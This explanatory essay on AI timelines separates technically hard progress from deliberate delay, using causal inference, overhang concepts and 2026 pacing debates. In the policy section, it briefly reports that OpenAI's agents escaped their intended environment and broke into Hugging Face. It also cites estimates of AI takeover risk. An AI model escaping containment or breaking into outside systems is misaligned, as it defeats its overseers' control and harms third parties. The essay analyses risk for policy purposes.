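# Late because it is hard or late because it is held back: technical difficulty and deliberate delay in advanced AI

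## Two reasons advanced AI could arrive late

Advanced AI, meaning systems that outdo the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive later than its developers expect, either because the remaining research and engineering prove hard or because the people able to do the work decide to wait. People have long disagreed about whether a late arrival would be good or bad for safety, and both sides tend to speak of "longer timelines" or "more time" without saying which kind of lateness they mean.

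Suppose that AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, stays there for five years, and decisively passes it in 2041. This could happen in two ways. In the first, laboratories keep trying to advance but fail because they lack an idea that nobody has until 2040. In the second, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035, and restart it in 2040. The second scenario comes from Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement, as described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long a shared pause can hold. The first is invented here for comparison.

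The year advanced AI arrives would not show whether it was hard to build or deliberately held back, but the world at that point may differ a good deal between the two cases. If it was hard to build, the laboratories have spent five years of computing power on failed experiments, the decisive idea is new, and perhaps a single company has it. If it was held back, several companies may have known for years roughly what to try next, the chips they would have used for it have been serving customers or standing idle, and the weaker of the two countries has had five years to catch up. Inspectors of some sort presumably also know where the chips are, which nobody needed to know in the first case. Safety researchers have had expert-level models to study for five years in both cases, though during a deliberate delay they may have had help from colleagues who would otherwise have been working on capability.

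### Terms

A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches a stated capability level. The level has to be stated because AI that does all of a company's programming and AI that outdoes every expert can arrive years apart. *Takeoff* is roughly the period between those two points, when AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. *How to pace the US frontier* is a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote Plan A. It marks the start of takeoff with an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, and the end with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its example figure for the length of takeoff at full speed is a year and a half. A long timeline can end in a short takeoff. A delay can come before or during takeoff, and the pause in Plan A comes late in takeoff, when the models are already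 very capable.

The *frontier* is the highest capability level any developer has reached, whether or not the public can use the model. Developers advance it largely with *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

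A *lead* is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its closest rival at current speeds. *Catch-up time* is the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Catch-up time can be longer than the lead. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to reach a halted leader. This is because 81 percent of the follower's progress at the outset comes from *diffusion*, the passage of methods, model outputs or stolen models from the leader to others. Once the leader stops, the follower begins to run out of new things to copy and has to rely on its own research. The AI Futures Project's figures, as Gan reports them, are similar, with a lead of four to eight months for the leading country and a catch-up time of about a year for its rival.

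*State hazard* is risk that accrues for every month a model of a given capability exists. *Step hazard* is risk that accrues with every advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Gan, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day high up carries some danger and so does each stretch of the ascent. A climber who goes half as fast spends twice as many days on the mountain but faces the same danger from the ascent itself.

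In Gan's model, hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent, which corresponds to an H of about 1.386. Suppose, for illustration, that half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that developers make takeoff last twice as long without learning anything about safety. The state hazard doubles and the step hazard stays the same, so H rises to about 2.08 and the probability to 87.5 percent. If all of it were step hazard, the same slowdown would leave the probability at 75 percent. In this model, a slowdown lowers the risk only if people use the added months to make the later models safer.

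### Who waits, and how

*Technical lateness* is when advanced AI arrives late because the remaining research or engineering is hard. Economists would call this exogenous, meaning that nobody chose it. *Deliberate delay* is when advanced AI arrives late because actors who could go faster choose to slow down or stop, and it matters a great deal who they are.

A single company can delay its own AI development, but if it waits alone, it delays the frontier only until a rival passes it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. It also postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI halted parts of its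 frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A single country can delay AI development by restricting all the companies on its soil. Foreign rivals would continue, though perhaps more slowly. The AI Futures Project argues that American restraint would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could steal or distil (train their own models on) would be less capable. If all the leading countries delay together, as in Plan A, they hold back the frontier itself for as long as their agreement lasts.

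The other division is by form. In a *pause*, capability research stops for a time; in *pacing*, it continues below full speed. Usage varies here. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as one way of pacing, and puts it first among four options for the US government, which could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Even that would leave some movement, since companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run. The remaining options let capability research continue:

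- The government sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish.
- Companies may use only older models for AI research, for example models that finished training at least nine months before.
- Outside assessors hold each company below a maximum level of existential risk, for example 1 percent a month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "pacing" more narrowly, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This narrow sense is more useful because rivals are in a different position when the leader halts than when it slows down. Actual cases can be mixed, as when OpenAI stopped some of its work and continued the rest.

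Some delays come from neither technical difficulty nor a choice to be cautious. A shortage of chips can hold AI back, and so can a trade rule. According to Fortune (2026), export controls kept two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks in 2026.

### Three arguments, and how they slide

There are three arguments that a late arrival could be dangerous. One is about *overhang*, a stock of unused inputs that could make progress unusually fast once it is put to use. The input is usually compute, though writers disagree about which inputs count. The later advanced AI arrives, the larger the stock and the less time people have to react when progress resumes.

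Another is that while the frontier advances slowly or not at all, more companies and countries get close to it, through their own research and through diffusion. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless or malicious.

According to the argument from racing, a developer that is well ahead has time to spend months on safety. A delay that lets its rivals draw close takes away that time and gives every developer a reason to do less safety work.

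Arguments that longer timelines are dangerous do not necessarily apply to deliberate delay. One such argument is that if the key ideas for advanced AI are found only in 2045, chips will by then be so plentiful that a hundred groups can use the ideas at once. This counts against a five-year pause only if chips would pile up during the pause and remain available to everyone, as they would if researchers were merely stuck. They might, but an agreement to pause could also restrict chip production or track who holds the chips. The assumption is easy to miss because "longer timelines" covers both kinds of delay.

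People can also make this mistake in the opposite direction, by reasoning from technical difficulty to deliberate delay. A safety researcher who learns that advanced AI is twenty years away rather than five has reason to be relieved, because that leaves fifteen more years to work. It does not follow that a two-year pause would also make AI safer. Rivals may spend those two years catching up, and a government may change its mind and end the pause with the safety work half done. The value of a pause also depends on what there is to study during it, which is Amodei's reason for thinking that a pause made little sense in 2023.

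### The calls for pacing in 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to a 2023 open letter. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began to call for delay, and some of the laboratories acted on those calls. Deliberate delay is now a policy that governments can adopt or reject, so people are likely to use any general claim about late AI to argue for or against a particular policy.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter released in July 2026, had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies by the next day, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance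 tools" for pacing. They want the option of slowing down later, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They are turning to government, they say, because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

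Amodei, who had signed it, went further in September and explicitly called for slower progress. He was persuaded by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and by the Hugging Face incident. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

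*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation and describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds. According to a summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. The speed limit is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

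Some critics want a pause instead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) pictures a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading the sequel he changed the figure to 85.

Opponents of a slowdown object that it would help China. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that within days of the September essay, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Trump demands that the United States keep its lead, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI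 as warnings mount* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the race can be won either by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies in the sequel that the United States has other means of restraining China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

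## What late arrival reveals and what imposing a delay changes

Someone who learns that advanced AI is still decades away can infer that the problem is probably harder than it looked, and that progress may stay slow even after the breakthrough. If a government delays AI by decades by banning the work, the delay supports neither conclusion, because the ban doesn't make the problem any harder. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and effects, has a notation for the difference between observing a delay and imposing one.

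### Seeing and doing

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) compares two reports about a barometer, one from a person who observed that it reads x and one from a person who set it to x. Only the observation tells us anything about an incoming storm, but ordinary probability theory gives the same forecast for both because it conditions on the event "the barometer reads x" in each case. Pearl therefore writes P(y | X = x) for the probability of y after someone observes that X equals x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y when someone holds X at x "by deliberate action".

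Calculating the second probability requires a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a mechanism that sets its value. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 1995) uses a garden sprinkler as an example. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither, although the pavement still gets wet. Galles and Pearl therefore delete the arrow from season to sprinkler before they calculate.

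The difficulty of the research affects when AI arrives, and the arrival date affects how many years are available for safety work. P(catastrophe | late) is the probability of catastrophe given that AI arrives late, including whatever the lateness implies about its causes, such as the difficulty of the research. P(catastrophe | do(delay)) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody imposes a delay, and it includes only the delay's effects.

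Pearl shows that an outcome is equally likely whether we observe that a variable has some value or set it to that value, if, once we know the value, knowing its causes would not help us predict the outcome. For AI, this would mean that a delay leaves the world equally dangerous whether it comes from a hard problem or a treaty. That is unlikely, because the state of chips and ideas and the positions of rivals would be very different in the two cases.

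### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. AI is hard to build with probability 0.3. Independently, the world coordinates to hold AI back with probability 0.1. AI arrives late if either is true.

| World | Probability | Arrival | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, uncoordinated | 0.63 | Early | 0.4 |
| Hard, uncoordinated | 0.27 | Late | 0.3 |
| Easy, coordinated | 0.07 | Late | 0.1 |
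| Hard, coordinated | 0.03 | Late | 0.1 |

The late worlds have a total probability of 0.37. The risk given late arrival is (0.27 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.1) / 0.37, or about 0.25, against 0.40 given early arrival. Lateness in this example is mostly a sign of difficulty, so the gap of 15 percentage points is not the amount by which a delay would cut the risk. Learning that AI is late raises the probability that it is hard from 30 percent to 81 percent, while imposing a delay leaves that probability at 30 percent.

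Suppose now that a government finds itself in the top row, where AI is easy and no international agreement exists, and orders a delay that it enforces badly. Some laboratories continue in secret and others continue abroad. No row of the table gives the risk in this case, because every late world in the table is either hard or coordinated. Call the missing figure r. If somebody imposed such a delay whatever the state of the world, and it changed nothing where AI would have been late anyway, then

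P(catastrophe | do(delay)) = 0.63r + 0.27 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.63r + 0.091.

Without the policy, the risk across all four rows is 0.343. The policy lowers this to 0.28 if r is 0.3, but raises it to about 0.41 if r is 0.5 because rivals catch up and the laboratories restart in a hurry. The policy would lower the risk to the 0.25 found among late worlds only if r were about 0.25, and nothing in the table supports that value.

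More observations of the same kind would not help. Galles and Pearl describe the usual remedy, which is to group cases by the factor that might have triggered the action, estimate the action's effect within each group, and average the results. But their definition of an effect that can be calculated from observations assumes that every combination of the observed variables has some chance of occurring, and here the group that matters contains no late cases. Finding r requires an account of what happens during a badly enforced delay, such as how much compute accumulates and how fast rivals catch up.

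It also matters what the delay consists of. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994), a paper on a dispute in decision theory, distinguishes between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. Late arrival is an event that many actions could bring about. A 90-day waiting period, a national ban and a treaty with chip inspectors would each have its own r, so "do(delay)" is incomplete without specifying which one is meant.

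### What technical lateness implies about takeoff

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the research group Forethought, contains the case for taking lateness as good news. To examine when work to make AI go well would do the most good, Forethought compares three futures, in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 future, a current American front-runner probably gets there first, software improvements drive a rapid takeoff, and there is little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrives. In the 2045 future, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of the economy for years. Takeoff is probably slower than in the other two, and people may have a good deal of human-level AI labour to use during takeoff.

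Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff after a late arrival. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, improving chip designs or expanding chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on building factories, which is slow. Also, if each increment of intelligence is difficult, expensive or slow to achieve, that both delays AI's arrival and slows its improvement afterwards.

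Such a common cause operates in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI timelines and takeoff that the forecasters ran many times with different assumptions. Once AI does all AI research and only its judgement about research directions and experiments keeps improving, the quantity b is the time AI takes to double its acceleration of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 4.2 months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months if intelligence had no limits. In the median case b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the last.

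The share of runs with a b below 0.7 is 17 percent overall and 35 percent among those in which AI outdoes the best human programmers in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after that point. It also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research judgement.

Selecting the runs that reach a milestone in a certain year is conditioning. Intervening would mean taking a run that was going to reach the milestone in 2027 and stopping all research in it for two years. The milestone would move to 2029, but b would not change, and the run would not become like those that reach the milestone in 2029 without a pause.

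It is unclear how far to trust the correlation, because the modellers partly set it by hand. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts it and suspects that takeoff after a long wait could be extremely fast, partly because so much compute will have accumulated by then.

An older model shows that even when AI is late for technical reasons, takeoff can be either fast or slow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With a median training requirement of 10^36 operations, using 2020 algorithms, it gives about a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. With a requirement of 10^31, the chance is about 40 percent. Easier AI comes sooner and takes off faster in this model, which agrees with Forethought.

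But Davidson also finds that the relation reverses if one holds the difficulty of full automation fixed. When partly capable AI appears long before fully capable AI, it speeds up research for years, so takeoff is slow but full automation comes earlier. When it appears only shortly before, humans have to do nearly all the research without it, so full automation comes later and takeoff is fast. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays full automation by about three years. These estimates are from early 2023, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the model's date for human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The direction of the two effects probably does not depend on the dates.

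Progress would be most abrupt if AI were late because a single idea was missing. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary based on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, AI algorithms could become very easy to improve if someone finds one last key insight once much else is ready. Laboratories that had been stuck for five years would already have the chips, data, staff and customers for a much better system, and would need only the insight.

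The worked example obscures this possibility by using one average risk for all hard, uncoordinated worlds. The 0.3 probability that AI is hard could consist of a 0.2 probability of steep diminishing returns and a 0.1 probability of a missing idea. If nobody coordinates, the risk could be 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The average risk in hard, uncoordinated worlds would still be 0.3, and the risk given late arrival would still be about 0.25. But someone who learns that AI is late because an idea is missing, and that nobody is coordinating, should be more worried than someone who sees it arrive early.

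While laboratories are still trying, outsiders may be able to tell diminishing returns from a missing idea. Under diminishing returns, progress continues, but each step takes more resources than the last. If an idea is missing, extra compute and staff achieve little, possibly for years. During a pause, much less of this evidence appears, because nobody is running the experiments. A country that pauses may therefore restart knowing little more about how hard the remaining problem is than when it stopped, whereas under pacing it would keep learning, but more slowly.

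### Which of Forethought's reasons survive

Forethought takes each arrival date as given and asks where effort is best spent. It does not argue that a delay would produce the benefits of the futures in which AI arrives later. A reader who wants to use the note in an argument about pauses has to separate the reasons that concern the causes of the date from those that concern its effects.

Forethought expects the risk of AI takeover to be lower in the later futures, partly because takeoff will probably be slower. That reason rests on why AI is late in those futures, so it does not apply to a deliberate delay. Other benefits and some drawbacks depend largely on how much time passes, so a deliberate delay would bring them too. Forethought also expects less risk because the later futures have eight to eighteen more years of science, philosophy and security research than the 2027 one, though a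 two-year pause would add only two. On the other side, it expects China to have more influence the later AI arrives, and it worries about spending more years in a period when early AI makes engineered pandemics easier and great powers may fight over the lead.

One argument for deliberate delay is that the current methods of building AI are more likely to still be in use after a pause. Forethought suggests that these methods might be unusually safe, because models pre-trained on human text acquire a deep understanding of human values. If superintelligence is late because it is hard to build, laboratories that are stuck will look for other methods, which makes them less likely to build it with the current ones. A pause on capability research gives them less chance to look for alternatives.

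Learning that advanced AI will arrive later is not always good news. Two Forethought researchers estimated how much the future would be worth for different arrival dates if AI does not take over. Both put the value highest for 2035, about 30 to 50 percent above 2027 and 55 to 90 percent above 2045. They rated 2027 lower mainly because of the danger that a handful of people seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. They describe many of their inputs as guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

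### What a deliberate delay is evidence of

In the worked example, the probability that AI is hard starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.81 for someone who learns that AI will be late. It returns to 0.3 if that person then learns that the delay is due to governments agreeing to hold AI back. The agreement explains the lateness, so the lateness is no longer evidence that AI is hard, and the agreement itself does not suggest that an idea is missing.

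That exact return holds only if coordination and difficulty are independent, and they may not be. The signers of the July 2026 letter were worried because AI looked close. If governments agree to wait for the same reason, a deliberate delay is weak evidence that AI is easy.

Deliberate delay is stronger evidence about institutions. A world that delays AI on purpose has probably shown that rival governments can negotiate, accept inspections and bear some economic cost. But Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that if society manages a pause at all, there is a considerable chance that it will turn into an indefinite ban. He compares a pause to the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes, which governments may never lift. So even someone who hopes for a short pause has reason to expect a longer one once a pause begins.

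A delay can also be a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's partial halt, for example, followed the Hugging Face break-in. If laboratories usually delay because they are alarmed, those that halt may have more incidents than those that don't, and someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that halting is dangerous. Galles and Pearl mention a similar problem with a patient who vomits after taking a drug, where the cause may be the drug or the condition it was prescribed for.

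### Do only coordinating worlds delay?

Coordination biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If only worlds with capable governments delay AI on purpose, their good outcomes are partly due to those governments, and they might have done well without the delay.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the chance of AI takeover at different levels of political will to deal with the risk, from 7 percent with strong international cooperation to 75 percent with almost no effort. Not all of this 68-point difference can be credited to slowing down, because a world with more political will would also spend more on safety and security.

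*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses an example in which a common cause fully determines two things that do not affect each other. In the extreme case, delay and survival could be related in this way. Suppose that capable institutions exist with probability 0.1, that worlds with them always delay AI and always survive, that other worlds do neither, and that delay itself has no effect on survival. An observer would find that every world that delayed survived, yet forcing a delay on a randomly chosen world would leave its chance of survival at 10 percent. Even if delay does help, a perfect record of survival after delay would not be enough to show it.

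The table has a milder version of the same problem. Among the easy worlds, the risk is 0.4 without coordination and 0.1 with it, but every coordinated world also delays, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 30-point difference is due to waiting. To find out, we would need to know the risk in an easy world where governments share safety methods and guard their models together but build at full speed. Waiting would account for 5 of the 30 points if that risk were 0.15, and for 25 if it were 0.35.

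This inflates the case for a pause whenever the proposed pause would come about without that coordination, as with a single company's waiting period, a national ban, or a treaty without inspections. An advocate of such a pause who cites the good outcomes of well-coordinated worlds is relying on a row of the table that does not apply to the policy.

Forecasts can contain the same error. People could bet on whether a catastrophe will happen, with the bets void unless governments agree to a pause. But the odds would reflect everything that a pause implies about the world. The blogger Dynomight (2025) makes this argument about conditional markets in general in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem goes away if the bets are conditional on decisions made at random. No government will decide on a treaty at random. A regulator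 could, however, randomly assign companies waiting periods between the 60 and 90 days that Amodei recommends and see whether longer ones lead to fewer incidents, though this would reveal little about the effect of a treaty on catastrophe.

The objection loses much of its force when coordination is an effect of the policy. If two governments set up chip inspections to make a pause possible, and the inspections also make each side less afraid of the other, then the inspections are part of what the policy achieved. Subtracting their benefit would leave out part of the policy's effect.

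In the worked example, a policy that raised the probability of coordination from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the overall risk from 0.343 to 0.316. That assumes the additional coordination reduces risk as much as the coordination that would have happened anyway, which is optimistic. Governments that agree only after years of outside pressure probably cheat more than governments that needed no persuading. If the risk in the newly coordinated worlds were 0.25 instead of 0.1, the overall risk would fall only to 0.331, less than half the reduction.

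The July letter is meant to raise the probability of coordination, so the fact that only coordinated worlds delay is not an objection to it. Plan A is harder to classify because the scenario assumes its international agreement. Its outcomes are a fair guide to what such an agreement would achieve, but the value of campaigning for one is that benefit multiplied by how much the campaign raises the chance of an agreement, which may be small and may change over time. The table omits the case in which a country orders its own laboratories to stop but cannot check on anyone else's, and the risk that country faces is r.

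## Which inputs pile up while AI is late

A badly enforced delay could be worse than no delay if chips, data and money accumulate while laboratories wait, because AI might improve unusually fast once they resume. People now use this argument mostly against pauses, but it began as a worry about AI that is late because nobody knows how to build it.

### Four things people call overhang

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) consider a case where computing power keeps doubling but the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, computing power is so cheap and plentiful that people can run enormous numbers of copies of the AI, and AIs may soon outnumber humans. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines hardware overhang in the same way on its reference page *Hardware overhang* and adds the opposite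 case. If the software is ready while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive to run and will stay rare for a while.

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman had made this argument some years earlier in a talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as any project can afford, leaving little for more copies. AI can then improve only about as fast as hardware does. If software holds AI back, hardware will keep improving past the point where it could run a human-level AI, so whoever finds the missing algorithm can run many copies at once. Sandberg and Shulman leaned towards software as the obstacle, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in AI. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently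 for a late, smooth AI takeoff. Forethought expects late takeoffs to be slower, but it is reasoning about diminishing returns rather than a missing idea.

Sandberg mentions slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as a possible precaution, though he doubts anyone would want to. So an early version of the overhang argument was a reason to deliberately delay progress in chips rather than AI research.

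One objection is that developers would not leave cheap hardware unused while they waited for an idea. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* points out that hardware can partly replace good software, so a project that found hardware cheap and helpful would already be using a lot of it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it grossly implausible that one insight would be enough after sixty years of slow and steady progress. Both objections make the original overhang less likely. But chips running one kind of AI can be moved to a better kind within days, so the objection about unused hardware applies only where the new method would need no more chips than the old one did.

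Most writers on pauses use "overhang" in a different sense. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found no agreed definition and got different answers when he asked friends. He proposes that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. If the largest run so far used 10^26 operations and a laboratory could use 10^28 next month, the overhang is a factor of 100. An overhang in this sense can exist at any level of capability, even when no idea is missing.

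A third meaning is the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's later post, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work) and could run it on about eight. The training cluster could therefore run some 1,250 copies. The commenter adds that a model three times larger needs nine times the compute to train but only three times the compute to run, so the gap widens as models grow. This gap appears after every large training run, whether AI is early or late. A delay matters here mainly because the world has more chips when the delay ends.

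The last meaning is room for better algorithms. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* describes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than older ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what could happen if AI systems found such improvements themselves, without waiting for new chips. There may be a lot of room. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of stopping AI development, note in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025) that a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb. Unlike a stock of chips, this room doesn't grow during a delay, because research uses it up and halting research leaves it unchanged.

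### Five inputs under five obstacles

Chips seldom stand idle, even when AI makes no progress, because their owners can rent them out. They count toward an overhang only if their owners could quickly move them to frontier training once the obstacle is gone. The table applies this test to five inputs. Each column assumes a single obstacle that eventually goes away. Missing ideas and too little compute are technical obstacles, and the other three are deliberate delays. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

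| Input | Missing ideas | Too little compute | Cap on training runs | Halt to all capability research | Limits on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Grow; ready when the idea comes | Grow; used on arrival | Grow; barred from large runs, so a stock builds up | Grow more slowly; ready when research resumes | Grow little; fully used |
| Algorithms | Minor ones grow and are used | Grow; some wait for larger runs | Grow; mostly used under the cap | Grow little | Grow; some wait for larger runs |
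| Data | Grow; mostly used | Grow; some wait for compute | Grow; a capped run can't use them all | Grow through customers; wait | Grow; some wait for compute |
| Money | Depends on revenue and patience | Grows; spent on chips | Grows with revenue; can't buy larger runs | Revenue continues; investors may leave | Grows; bids up the price of chips |
| Researchers | Busy searching, while investors pay them | Busy, but short of chips | Busy with algorithms and products | Leave, or move to safety work | Busy, but short of chips |

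When compute is the obstacle, laboratories use each new chip as it arrives, and advanced AI comes when there is just enough compute. Deliberate limits on chip production have the same effect. Stein-Perlman thinks it is far too strong to say that slowing AI creates an overhang, since making compute more expensive does not. Under a cap on training runs, however, companies can keep buying chips for customers and small experiments while the largest runs stay the same size, so the gap between the largest run they make and the largest they could afford keeps growing.

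Better algorithms mostly do not pile up under a cap on the number of operations in a training run, because laboratories can use them as they appear. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a rate invented for this example, then after three years a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken eight times as many operations at the start. People sometimes estimate the jump when a cap ends by multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in algorithms, which counts the algorithms twice if laboratories have already used them under the cap. Methods that help only at larger scale do have to wait for the cap to end. Under a halt to all capability research, few new algorithms appear, but any that do remain unused until the halt ends.

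*Data.* People who use AI services keep producing records during a halt, and these records help to train later models. A company may be able to store them, but it cannot store the data that a more capable model would have generated, because nobody has built that model. Data therefore piles up in most columns, though probably with less effect than its volume suggests.

*Money.* Revenue from existing models continues in every column, but investment depends on what people expect to happen next. Jeffrey Heninger's survey *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that investors take even a temporary ban as a sign that the technology will not be the next big thing. Venture capital would leave quickly and might return quickly. The same could happen without a ban if laboratories spent five years looking for an idea and did not find one. When chip production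 is the limit, unspent money may accumulate, but once that limit is gone, the money can buy chips only as fast as manufacturers can make them.

*Researchers.* Skilled researchers are hard to stockpile. Heninger expects students to avoid a banned field and some of its researchers to change careers, and thinks they would take longer to win back than investors. Losing researchers mattered more in 2023 than it does now, because AI agents now do part of the work. In September 2026, Fortune reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI were at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. But people still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A laboratory that halts for two years may therefore lose some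 of its staff, but it keeps its agents, and the more chips it has at the end, the more agents it can run.

### OpenAI's case for arriving early

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, quotes his reasons. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier. They also seemed likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and a slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

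If overhang means the gap between the largest training run made so far and the largest that developers could afford, Altman's claim looked wrong when he made it. In the spring of 2023, the compute for a leading language model's final training run cost perhaps $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around a trillion dollars. If advanced AI had arrived that year, its developers could have raised their spending many times over. One participant in the LessWrong discussion made this objection, but added that the claim would make sense if progress depended on a few decisive insights, because chips would pile up until somebody had those insights. Bostrom originally used "overhang" in this sense. But many people who expect a slow takeoff, which Altman hoped for, do not think that progress depends on such insights.

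The claim also holds if the danger is the total number of chips in the world when advanced AI arrives, because there would be fewer chips if it arrived earlier. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the smartest AIs would need nearly all the world's computing power to run, so no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of fast copies. This limit applies only if a model needs a great deal of computing power to run as well as to train. A model like GPT-4, if it really runs on eight processors, needs far too little for the limit to apply.

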